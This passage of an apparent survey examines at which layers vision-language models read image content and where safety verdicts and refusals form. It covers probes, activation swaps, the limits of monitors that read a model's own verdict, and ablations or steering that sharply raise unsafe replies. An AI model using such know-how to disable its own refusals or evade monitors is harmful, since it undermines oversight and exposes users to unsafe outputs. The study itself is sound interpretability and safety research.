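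Position information can be available well before the locating heads use it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained probes to predict where in the image grid each image token came from. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 13 in LLaVA-13B, close to the locating heads. In InternVL it peaked at layer 7, about nine layers before the locating heads.

They also argue that the models draw a box around whatever region contains an object's tokens, however those tokens are arranged. When they surrounded an object with random copies of its own tokens, the predicted box grew to match. Shuffling the tokens inside the object left LLaVA-7B's score at 35.3%. They call the effect of shuffling slight overall, but InternVL's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement clearly matters in that model.

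A depth measured on bounding boxes shouldn't be used for questions about spatial relations either. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that models can still answer such questions when their boxes are badly wrong, as long as a rough layout of the objects remains available. The layers that determine the exact edges of a box may therefore contribute little to answering whether a dog is left of a cat.

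### Which object is closer

The layer at which a fact becomes readable can also differ between models. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven models which of two objects was closer to the camera ("depth" in their title means this distance). In ordinary photographs, closer objects tend to look larger and sit lower in the frame, so a model could answer from size and position alone. Zou and Marttinen trained their probes on scenes they had rendered so that these two cues were unrelated to distance.

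For each object, they averaged the states of the image tokens that covered it. They then trained a linear probe on the difference between the two averages to predict which object was closer.

| States read | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the projector | 74.0% | 62.5% |
| Input to the first decoder layer | 99.7% | 66.0% |
| After the first decoder layer | near 100% | near 100% |

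A linear probe can thus decode the order of distances as soon as the image enters Qwen3-VL-8B, and one layer later in Gemma-4-12B. Zou and Marttinen point out that this shows where the order becomes easy to read, not where it first exists. A projector can't add facts about the scene, so the output of Qwen's encoder must already contain the order in a form that a linear probe can't fully read. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* similarly finds that most spatial information comes from the vision encoder and that the middle layers of the language model play a secondary role.

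This seems to conflict with Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who found that a patch's grid position was almost undecodable at the end of the vision encoder and became decodable again inside the language model. The two results may be compatible, because an encoder could preserve the relative layout of objects without storing exact coordinates in each token.

Probe results at the final token depend on whether the probe predicts the object's identity or the letter of the correct answer. Zou and Marttinen's question listed the objects as options A and B in random order. On the rendered scenes, probes on the final token could barely predict which object was closer at any layer. But probes for the correct letter improved sharply around the middle layers, peaking at 91.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.3% in a LLaVA-OneVision model. A researcher who probed only for the object's identity would conclude that the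 distance order never reaches the final token.

When the closer object sat higher in the frame, the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens predicted the distance order correctly in 99.0% of scenes, but the model answered correctly in only 42.8%. Zou and Marttinen pushed the two objects' tokens further apart along the probe's direction, towards the order the probe had predicted. At layer 7 of Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised accuracy on those scenes to 71.4%, while random directions left it at about 42%. A similar edit in Gemma-4-12B raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%. The distance order is almost perfectly readable in both models, but strengthening it changes many answers only in Qwen.

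### Is the language backbone responsible?

In the horizon study, LLaVA-1.5 stops using the image earlier in the network than Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 on both kinds of benchmark. Its heads for naming and locating objects also come earlier. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) attributes such shifts to the language backbone.

They trained a probe at each layer to predict a dog's breed from the final token's state, using the question "Does this image show an animal?" for every image. They then changed the prompt and checked at which layers the probes stopped working. Replacing "image" with "picture" changes only the wording, replacing "animal" with "plane" changes the answer, and asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" changes only the answer format. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing "show" with "feature", another wording change, cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, but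 accuracy recovered in later layers. With "plane", accuracy stayed low. With the new answer format, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined, which they interpret as the model forming a decision before putting it into words.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual content arrives, wording has little effect | 1–4 | 1 |
| The question's wording mixes with the image | 5–11 | 2–10 |
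| The decision forms | 12–15 | about 10–20 |
| The model prepares the output | 16–32 | 21–28 |

The stages occur in the same order, but Qwen2-VL starts preparing its output about 75% of the way through its layers, compared with 50% for LLaVA. To find the cause, Yu and Lee also tested LLaVA-NeXT with a LLaMA-3 backbone. It has four times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, different instruction-tuning data, and a backbone trained on a different text corpus, but its stages closely matched those of LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that none of these three factors matters much and that the backbone's architecture determines the layers at which the stages occur.

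The control supports only part of this conclusion, because it shows only that the particular changes between the two LLaVA models left the stages in place. Qwen2-VL has a different vision encoder, a different way of splitting images into tokens and different training data, and any of these could have moved the stages even though LLaVA-NeXT's changes didn't. Yu and Lee list the size of image tokens, the training of the vision encoder and the training objectives as factors that could redistribute the stages in other models. It is also doubtful that the difference should be called "architecture". Yu and Lee describe Qwen's language model as an entirely different transformer design, but it shares its main components with LLaMA, including rotary position encoding and the same type of feed-forward step. Because the comparison has only LLaMA-type models on one side and one Qwen model on the other,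 every difference between the two sides explains the result equally well.

Results from more models make it more plausible that the language backbone affects the depth. In the paired-image swaps of Bhutani and colleagues, the image states stopped being sufficient at a relative depth of 31% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33% in Idefics3-8B, which has a Llama 3 backbone and a different vision encoder and training data. In three models with Qwen backbones, this happened later, at 41% (Qwen3.5-9B), 48% (InternVL3.5-8B) and 50% (Qwen2-VL-7B). However, the range within the Qwen group is as wide as the gap between the two groups.

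Better vision, the competing explanation that Wu, Wang and colleagues prefer, fits the text-reading scores poorly. Shi and colleagues cut off the image after a given layer in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the models' TextVQA scores.

| Model | Image available until | Full score | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | layer 24 of 32 (75%) | 47.2% | 44.8% |
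| LLaVA-1.5-13B | layer 32 of 40 (80%) | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | layer 28 of 36 (78%) | 77.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | layer 20 of 28 (71%) | 82.8% | 15.3% |

After a cut at a similar depth, the Qwen models score less than half as much as LLaVA. They should match it if they read everything that LLaVA reads and then used their extra layers for finer detail, so they seem to read even the easy text later. This holds at both sizes. The timing is therefore a property of the model family, which includes the backbone but also everything else that its developers keep the same.

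Models that share a backbone can still differ in depth. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B both use Qwen2-7B, but in the logit-lens study of recoloured objects, the seen colour took the lead three layers later in Qwen2-VL-7B, which the backbone's architecture can't explain. The handover of a count was similar in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a Qwen3 backbone but differ in their encoders and entry design. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same pattern on an older backbone, so the shared backbone may not explain the similarity.

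Training matched models that differ only in their language backbone could settle whether the backbone sets the depth. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used matched models in this way to compare entry designs. Existing models allow a check without new training. The ten that Long and colleagues tested include versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP that all use Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA-type backbone. If the backbone sets the depth, the image should start to affect the final token at nearly the same layer in all three.

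## Comparing depth figures between models without being misled

A published readout depth usually comes from a curve with one value per layer, such as the share of answers that change when a researcher swaps the image tokens at that layer. Researchers use different rules to pick the layer they report from this curve, so two studies can give different depths for models that behave alike, or the same depth for models that behave differently.

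### Four rules, four layers

The table shows invented results for a 20-layer model that answers questions about the colour of a bus. The first row gives the share of answers that change when the image tokens' states are replaced with those from a photograph of a differently coloured bus. The second row gives the accuracy of a probe that predicts the colour from the image tokens. Guessing among the four possible colours would be 25% accurate.

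| Layer (invented results) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by the swap | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Probe accuracy | 62% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

- **Largest drop:** layers 12 to 14, where the share falls by 0.30.
- **First crossing of 0.5:** layer 11, halfway between the measurements at layers 10 and 12.
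- **End of dependence** (a share below 0.05): layer 18.
- **Start of decodability** (probe accuracy of at least 90%): layer 4.

The relative depth ranges from 20% to 90% even though the model and the photographs are the same. The choice of threshold also changes the depth, since the curve crosses 0.75 at layer 7.5 and 0.25 at about layer 13.3.

Results also depend on which layers the researchers test. Bhutani and colleagues first swapped states at eight layers per model and estimated the crossing by interpolation. In Gemma 4 12B, they tested layers 24 and 36 but none in between, and estimated the crossing at layer 28.6. When they tested every layer in that region, the estimate moved to 26.4. If they had reported the first of the original eight layers below the threshold instead of interpolating, the figure would have been 36.

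A curve can also cross a threshold more than once. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore count a crossover only if the seen colour still leads at the next layer, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues check that their handoff curves stay above 0.5 at every later layer. Other curves have no obvious step. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed all image tokens from a chosen layer onwards and found that accuracy on one-token answers changed smoothly with that layer. On such a curve, small random differences can decide which layer has the largest drop.

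### Five depths for LLaVA-1.5-7B

Researchers have studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 decoder layers, with most of these methods.

| Layer | Test | Rule | What it locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 (25%) | Hide the image from five neighbouring layers | Largest drop | Text tokens collecting image content |
| 13.5 (42%) | Logit lens on recoloured objects | First lasting lead | The seen colour overtaking the usual one |
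| 15 (47%) | Discard all image tokens, recognition-type benchmarks | End of dependence | Needed content having left the image tokens |
| 24 (75%) | Discard all image tokens, text-reading benchmarks | End of dependence | Needed content having left the image tokens |
| 29 (91%) | Set all image tokens to zero | Late second drop | Unclear |

The first figure comes from Palacios and colleagues, the second from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the next two from Wu, Wang and colleagues, and the last from Song and colleagues.

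Layer 13.5 corresponds to the event in the blue bus example where "blue" overtakes "yellow". Layers 8, 15 and 24 all concern content leaving the image tokens, but hiding the image does the most harm at layer 8, while the model can do without it at layers 15 and 24. None of these three tests shows which pathway the content took.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that probes could already detect the colour near layer 3, about a tenth of the way through the model. That was the shallowest depth they probed, so the colour may be decodable even earlier. None of the depth figures shows the layer where swapping the final token's state flips the answer. Che and colleagues looked for such a layer in LLaVA with a counting task but found none.

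Layer 29 doesn't match any of the four events. It may be a second look at the image, as Song and colleagues believe, or a reaction to the zeros.

The figures come from different questions and pictures, so they don't form a single timeline. For example, the colour crossover at 13.5 moves to 16.9 when the question is which of two objects is bigger. The depth at which a model stops depending on its image tokens is uncertain even for a single kind of question. *Find the Fungible* (2026) describes a method that discards LLaVA's image tokens at layer 25, and reports that text-heavy benchmarks require them past that layer.

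Comparing depth figures from different methods can exaggerate a difference between models. The figures for LLaVA alone range from layer 8 to layer 29, a span of 66 percentage points in relative depth, while the colour crossovers of ten different models span only 35. Layer 8 in LLaVA is at 25% depth, and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where that model can do without the image tokens on recognition-type benchmarks, is at 71%. When the discarding test is used for both models, the depths are 47% for LLaVA and 71% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

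Methods agree better when they measure the same event with similar rules. Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image tokens of a clear photograph with those of a plain grey one, and looked for the layer from which half of the image-dependent answers survived the swap. In LLaVA this was layer 9.3, close to the 9.5 from their first set of swaps. But in Gemma the two tests differed by 7.6 layers, so agreement in one model doesn't make them interchangeable.

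### Why a similarity score isn't a readout depth

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) reports a "fusion" layer for each of five models, and this layer is easy to mistake for a readout depth. Shalankin printed an instruction such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on each of 700 street photographs from 14 cities and asked the models to rate the photographs' visual appeal. The printed number shifted the ratings.

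Shalankin then compared the hidden states for the same photograph with and without the instruction. The fusion layer is the first where their cosine similarity reaches 0.95. The last column of the table shows where a probe first named the printed number with more than about 95% accuracy.

| Model | Fusion layer | Highest similarity | Probe succeeds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 0.999 (layer 15) | 12 |
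| Gemma-4-E4B | 2 | 0.994 (layer 2) | 6 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | None | 0.939 (layer 31) | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 0.933 (layer 1) | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | Below 0.90 | 7 |

Shalankin interprets high similarity as a sign that the shared visual content dominates the model's internal state, and concludes that the two Gemma models fuse text and vision almost instantly. But most of the photograph is the same in both runs, so the states could be similar without any fusion. A model that ignored the printed number completely would have a similarity of 1 at every layer.

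High similarity can also hide a difference that matters. Suppose one state is a vector of length 10, and the other is the same vector plus a perpendicular part of length 2 that encodes the printed number. Their cosine similarity is still above the threshold, at $10/\sqrt{104} \approx 0.98$. Something like this happens in Gemma-3-4B, where similarity peaks at 0.999 at layer 15, but from layer 12 a probe could tell which of six numbers was on the photograph with 98.3% accuracy.

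The fusion layer doesn't show whether the answer depends on the hidden states at that layer, because Shalankin didn't edit any. The threshold also determines which models appear to fuse. With a threshold of 0.93 instead of 0.95, Qwen3.5-4B would fuse at layer 1 and MiniCPM-V-4 at around layer 31.

*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) measures the cosine similarity of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens to their own states one layer later. The similarity is at least 0.92 from the first layer onwards, which the researchers call visual saturation. But a similarity of 0.92 allows a token to turn by up to 23 degrees per layer, so the tokens can change a lot over ten layers. The swaps by Bhutani and colleagues indicate that LLaVA's answers depend on these tokens until about layer 10.

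Shalankin's probe results are closer to the first of the four events, the start of decodability, but they also depend on the rule used to pick the layer. In Gemma-3-4B, the probe passed 95% accuracy at layer 12 and reached its maximum at layer 34, though accuracy rose only from 98.3% to 99.95% between those layers. The number therefore becomes decodable a third of the way through the model by the 95% threshold, but near the end by maximum accuracy.

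### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in depth to one feature of a model, a researcher has to keep the rest constant, including the task, the images, the prompt, the tokens edited, the layers tested and the rule for reading a depth from the curve. The models should also match in size and language backbone, unless one of these is the feature under study.

Reply length matters too. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* found that removing the image tokens early harmed captions in every model it tested, and that captions were more sensitive to early removal than one-token answers were.

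A knockout window of fixed width covers a different share of each model when the models have different numbers of layers. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compares a 3B model with 36 layers and 7B models with 28. A nine-layer window covers 25% of the 3B model's layers and 32% of the 7B models' layers. The researchers chose seven layers, partly for this reason. The smaller model has more layers here, so a model's size is a poor guide to its depth.

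Published comparisons control some of these factors:

- **Same pictures and rule:** Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the same 493 recoloured pictures, question and crossover rule for ten models. The models differ in size, backbone, vision encoder and training.
- **Same tokens and threshold:** Bhutani and colleagues swapped the same groups of tokens in seven models and applied the same 50% rule. But they adjusted the damage to the photographs for each model, and each model's own errors determined its test questions, so the seven models didn't answer the same set.
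- **Same encoder and window:** Zhang and colleagues used the same questions, vision encoder and nine-layer window for four LLaVA models. Two of them, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-8B, also process high-resolution images in the same way and both have 32 layers, but one has a Vicuna backbone and the other Llama 3.

The last pair comes closest to a test of the backbone alone. Image content reached the answer in the same order in both models. However, the study describes the shape of the curves, not a single depth per model, and a nine-layer window could easily hide a shift of two or three layers. The two backbones are also closely related, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

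Comparing Qwen3-VL-4B, a DeepStack model, with InternVL3.5-4B, a single-entry model, is useful for studying the point of entry. Both have a Qwen3 backbone with 36 decoder layers, so a given layer has the same relative depth in each. Salazar and colleagues have run the same paired swaps on both, so applying one rule to the two sets of curves would give comparable depths.

A difference between them still wouldn't prove that the point of entry was responsible, because the models also have different vision encoders and training data. But the number of layers couldn't explain it. The same is true of the difference Steinberg and Gal found between these two models when they removed text directions, although much of that difference may come from the method.

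### When relative depth helps, and when it hides a difference

Relative depth is useful when a deeper model spreads the same process over more layers. In InternVL2, the crossover for the question about which object is bigger comes at layer 17.5 of 32 in the 8B version and layer 26.0 of 48 in the 26B version, which are relative depths of 55% and 54%. The two models don't scale this way on the colour question, where the larger one crosses over much earlier.

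In other cases, which model's crossover comes earlier depends on whether depth is measured by layer number or as a share of the network. From the 7B to the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, the crossover for the size question moves later by layer number, from 16.9 to 18.1, but earlier in relative depth, from 53% to 45% of the network.

A finding is more convincing when it holds in both layer number and percentage of depth. On the colour question, the crossover comes later in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 in both units. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* found a shift in the same direction with a logit-lens measure on the image tokens. The halfway point of that measure moved from layer 22 (69%) to layer 33 (82%).

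Bhutani and colleagues tested how well relative depth carries over to a new model. They averaged the relative depth at which image swaps stopped working in six models and used the result to predict the layer in the seventh. The prediction was off by 3.7 layers on average, compared with about 4.9 if they had used the average layer number, so relative depth helps only modestly. Their test with the grey picture, run on the new model itself and corrected for the usual gap between the two tests, was off by only 1.5 layers.

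Percentages from different papers may also have different denominators. Shalankin lists 37 layers for Qwen3-VL-4B instead of 36, probably because the count includes the input to the first layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues place layer 3 of InternVL2-8B at 12% depth, although 3 out of 32 layers is 9%. Their figure is probably a percentage of the distance to the crossover rather than of the whole network.

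*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, saves hidden states at fixed fractions of the network, including 40%, 65% and 80%, so that models with 28 to 64 layers can be compared. In a 64-layer model, the 65% and 80% points are about ten layers apart, so a peak measured at 80% gives only a rough location. For one set of results, the researchers rescale the fractions so that the deepest probed layer counts as 100%, which turns the 40% point into 44–45%. A reader can avoid such mismatches by recalculating each percentage from the layer number and the total number of decoder layers.

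## Where a safety verdict about an image forms

Some safety judgments require the model to combine the image with the text, so they may form at a different depth from judgments about a colour or a count. For example, answering "Yes" to "Can I cross now?" is safe if the image shows a green light but dangerous if it shows a red one.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used paired swaps to look for the depth at which a safety verdict about an image forms. Other researchers have looked for "safety layers" by blocking layers, steering them, or measuring the distance between harmful and harmless inputs. Their results differ, partly because the tests respond to different events.

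### Pairs that differ in one detail

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built SSU-Bench, a dataset in which every image and every prompt is harmless on its own but some combinations are unsafe. In its 57 text pairs, the photograph stays the same and one word or number in the prompt changes. With a photograph of a railing at the edge of a drop, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In its 60 image pairs, the prompt stays the same and part of the picture changes. One prompt asks whether the user can serve the food in the picture to someone with a peanut allergy. Two annotators checked the images, prompts and combinations separately, and a pair was included only if they agreed on all of them.

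The models classified each combination instead of answering the question. The instruction told them to reply Yes if the image and prompt were safe together and No if they were unsafe. The researchers took the logits $z$ of these two words and computed the probability of a safe verdict:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

They then ran the unsafe input, replaced some of its hidden states at one layer with those from the safe run, and measured how much the verdict shifted. Their measure, called recovery, is the restoration score computed with $P_{\text{safe}}$, except that it can go above 1 or below 0.

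For the image pairs, the researchers swapped three groups of tokens in separate runs: the image tokens covering the edited region, the key word in the prompt, and the final token. The handoff layer is the first layer at which swapping the final token's state alone gives an average recovery $\bar R_{\text{final}}$ above one half:

$$h^\star = \min\{\,h : \bar R_{\text{final}}(h) > 0.5\,\}$$

The average covers only the image pairs for which the model judged both versions correctly, which were 25 of 60 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 15 for InternVL3-8B and 25 for Gemma-3-12B. Random guessing would get both versions right in about 15 of 60 pairs, so some of InternVL3's pairs may have passed by chance. The filter also accepted a gap between the two probabilities as small as one hundred-millionth. Recovery divides by that gap, so a pair that the model barely distinguished could change the average substantially.

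### From the edited region to the final token

In all three models, swapping the edited region in the early layers changed the verdict. The effect shrank with depth and was close to zero before swapping the final token began to have a strong effect. Even in early layers, recovery was generally below 1. The swap left out other patches that differed between the two runs, partly because the generative editor had changed pixels outside the intended region in 46 of the 60 pairs.

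| Model | Handoff, image pairs | Relative depth | Recovery one layer before | Recovery at the handoff | Handoff, text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | layer 44 of 64 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.51 | layer 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | layer 18 of 28 | 68% | 0.07 | 0.53 | layer 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | layer 26 of 48 | 56% | 0.39 | 0.90 | layer 26 |

The layer numbers start from zero.

The handoff is abrupt, but its exact position is uncertain by a layer or two. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 barely pass the threshold at the layers in the table. When the researchers put unsafe states into the safe run instead, the image-pair crossings came at layers 45, 20 and 25. In InternVL3, two layers are seven percentage points of relative depth.

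The edited region loses its influence before the final token gains much, so other tokens probably carry the evidence for a few layers in between. Swapping only the key word in the SSU-Bench experiment had little effect, but this doesn't rule out the text-mediated pathway, which Salazar and colleagues tested for by swapping all the query tokens at once. The evidence could be spread over several words of the question, the classification instruction, the formatting tokens or image patches outside the edited region.

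In every model, the text pairs handed off within one layer of the image pairs, although the evidence was a word in the text pairs and part of a picture in the image pairs. The handoff therefore probably marks the depth at which the model assembles its answer, whatever the source of the evidence. It may not be specific to safety either. When Osaka and colleagues asked the same Qwen and InternVL3 models to count coloured objects, the models needed access to the image until layers 43 and 20 respectively, close to their safety handoffs.

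Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also tested whether different pairs share a common signal. For each pair, they averaged the safe-minus-unsafe difference in the final token's state over all the other pairs and added the result to the unsafe run. This moved the verdict at about the same layers as the swap did, so part of the signal is common to many situations. But the safe answer was always "Yes" in these runs, so a direction that only favours "Yes" over "No" would have the same effect. Repeating the runs with "Yes" as the unsafe answer would show whether the direction represents the verdict or the word.

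The models also respond similarly to particular edits. For each model, the researchers took the change in the final token's state for every pair and tabulated the dot products between these changes. They then compared the tables across models and subtracted the similarity that remained after shuffling the pairs. For the image pairs, this excess similarity reached 0.45 to 0.50 after the handoffs, on a scale where two proportional tables score 1 before the subtraction. High similarity began near layer 40 in Qwen2.5-VL, layers 15 to 17 in InternVL3 and layer 23 in Gemma, even though the comparison used neither swaps nor verdicts. The models may therefore organise these judgments similarly, but a direction from one model wouldn't necessarily work in another.

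### A readout that repeats the model's mistakes

The same average difference can serve as a linear probe. The researchers left out one pair, computed the direction from the others, and scored the held-out inputs by how far their final-token states lay along it. This time they used all 60 image pairs, including those the model had misjudged.

| Model | First layer with AUC above 0.9 for the verdict | AUC at the handoff, model's verdict | AUC at the handoff, typical random direction | AUC at the last layer, correct label |
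|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 0.979 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | 18 | 0.940 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 20 | 0.995 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

At the handoff, the readout predicts the model's own verdict with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.995. Its AUC against the correct labels levels off at 0.75 to 0.82, even though the researchers built the direction from those labels.

If a model misreads the red light as green and judges that crossing is safe, its final token resembles that of a safe input, and the readout scores it as safe too. A monitor that relies on this signal would therefore miss the same danger as the model. The text pairs also show that the readout depends on the model's judgment. The models misjudged only 12–24% of the text inputs, and the readout's AUC against the correct labels was higher for text, at 0.84 to 0.94.

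The verdict was readable from the final token four layers before the handoff in Qwen2.5-VL and six layers before it in Gemma, but swapping that token during those layers didn't yet carry over most of the change. Later layers were probably still adding evidence from other tokens, as in the toy model of "blue" and "yellow".

High scores after the handoff are less informative. In the last layers, the best random directions scored nearly as high as the trained readout, probably because the verdict accounted for much of the variation between states. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, a single direction captured nearly half or more of the squared change between paired images at every layer from the handoff onwards.

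### A correct judgment in the earlier layers

These results leave open whether a model that gives the wrong verdict still has a correct judgment somewhere in its hidden states. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked at four depths for a judgment that correctly combines scene and request. Each group of examples paired a safe scene and a hazardous one with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. For example, asking how to serve a dish is unsafe if the food is spoiled, but asking for a description is safe either way. Only one of the four combinations in each group is unsafe, so a rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank it first in at most half of the groups.

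In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the final token ranked the unsafe combination first in 95.8% of the groups at layer 11 of 36 and in 83.1% at the last layer. In SmolVLM2-2.2B, the rate fell from 93.0% at layer 7 to 55.6% at the last layer. The information needed for a correct verdict is therefore readable about a third of the way through the network, and some of it is harder to read by the end.

A probe that detects an unsafe combination of image and request may be doing the combining itself, so its success doesn't show that the model has formed a verdict. The probe can add a score for "hazardous scene" to a score for "request to act", and only the unsafe combination gets both. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested this by running the image and the text separately, concatenating the two states and training a probe on them. It still ranked the unsafe combination first in 93.0% of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B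 and 85.9% in SmolVLM2. Most of the early signal therefore doesn't require the model to have related the scene to the request.

### Blocking layers and measuring angles

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, blocked a few layers at a time and measured the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply. This share rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. These layers therefore help the models refuse. In LLaVA-OneVision, bypassing the feed-forward steps in those layers reduced safety more than replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones.

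They also found that harmful and ordinary inputs were furthest apart at layer 17 of LLaVA-OneVision. The two groups came from different benchmarks, so some of the distance may reflect differences in subject or format. The blocking test doesn't have this weakness, but blocking whole layers also removes everything else those layers do.

Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, measured separation with angles. For safe inputs $S$ and unsafe inputs $U$, they computed at each layer

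$$d = \mathbb{E}[\theta(S,U)] - \mathbb{E}[\theta(S,S)]$$

The separation between safe and unsafe inputs is the average angle between the states of a safe and an unsafe input, minus the average angle between the states of two safe inputs. In the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, this separation was largest in the early layers and generally declined with depth. InternVL2.5-4B showed a similar decline, but its separation peaked at a different layer.

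They tested the effect on refusal only in Qwen3-VL-4B, by steering layers in its vision encoder, not its decoder. They varied the strength of the direction that separates unsafe from safe images. When they did this in encoder layers 7 to 10, the model refused between 6% and 96% of unsafe images, depending on the setting, compared with 84% without steering. It refused between 8% and 88% of safe images, compared with 32% without steering. At both extremes the model refused safe and unsafe images at similar rates, so the edit mostly changed how often it refused, without making it better at telling them apart.

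Safe and unsafe images were clearly separated in encoder layers 18 to 20, but steering there left refusal of unsafe images at 80–84%. Karamat and colleagues conclude that the direction separating safe from unsafe inputs in a layer doesn't necessarily control refusal. They didn't steer InternVL2.5-4B, so the similarity between the two models is only in their geometry. Steering the encoder changes the image representation before it reaches the decoder, so this experiment can't show at which decoder layer a verdict forms.

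### Does safety perception come before understanding?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that models miss risks in images because they assess safety before they fully understand the input. They studied MiniGPT-v2-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. They define safety layers as those where a small ablation makes the model much more likely to respond unsafely, and fused layers as those with well-developed representations of meaning that the model hasn't yet turned into words.

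The safety layers were found by removing one attention head at a time while the model processed 100 harmful requests it normally refused. Heads were ranked by how far their removal rotated the main direction of the last layer's activations, excluding those that also ranked highly on 100 ordinary questions. The top ten were mostly in early layers. Among requests the models had previously refused, removing the top five heads raised the share of unsafe replies by an average of 47 percentage points.

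They identified the fused layers from two-dimensional plots of the final token's state. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and benign inputs separated around layer 15 and mixed again in deeper layers. They also applied the logit lens and measured the share of the top five candidates that were readable words. This share began to rise steadily after layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL.

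The order of understanding and safety perception depends heavily on these definitions. Here, the sign of understanding is that harmful and benign inputs separate, which Fu and colleagues treat as the sign of a safety mechanism. If the same separation defined safety perception here, it would appear at the same layer as understanding.

Removing an early head also changes everything computed after it, and that head may only supply information that a later decision needs. The plots also include harmful images from the VLGuard benchmark. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues separated VLGuard's safe and unsafe images with an AUC of 0.989 using simple pixel statistics, so inputs can separate for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

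The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that refusal depends on some early attention heads. The layers Wang and colleagues used for their defence don't measure the size of the gap either, because they deliberately picked the safety layer closest to the fused one. They paired layer 13 with layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, and layer 17 with layer 18 in Qwen-VL.

### Noticing a danger and refusing

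Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, offer the most direct comparison with SSU-Bench because both studies used Gemma-3-12B. They computed the average difference between each model's states for explicitly harmful text and for benign inputs. They then added this difference to the states for benign inputs, one layer at a time, and found that it made refusal much more likely mainly at layers 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 to 48 in Gemma. Gemma's range includes its handoff at layer 26, but it covers more than half the network, so the overlap is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

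A second direction was more selective. It was the difference between harmful text that the model refused and risky image-text combinations that it failed to refuse. Adding it at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B or layer 15 of Gemma raised refusal much more for risky combinations than for benign inputs. Xiao and colleagues interpret this direction as awareness of a risk, which comes just before the layers that carry out the refusal.

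In 37% of 200 cases where Qwen3-VL-8B failed to respond safely, the reply seemed to ignore the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous object but missed its implications, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving general advice on swapping its parts. A monitor that detects the dangerous object could help in both kinds of case, but one that reads the model's own verdict would probably miss both.

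Research on text-only models also separates recognising harm from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that one multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal grows in later layers, in a direction almost at right angles to the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and diverge most in layers 20 to 28. The studies disagree about how similar the directions are in the middle layers, but both find them distinct in the late layers.

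### Refusal follows the text more than the image

A refusal may also depend little on the picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models for individual neurons that cause refusal. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 per model, concentrated in the feed-forward steps of the middle layers. For harmful images with a neutral question, they found 0 to 9 using the same search, and switching these off had no consistent effect on new images. Switching off the text neurons lowered the refusal rate for harmful images with a neutral question by an average of 20 percentage points.

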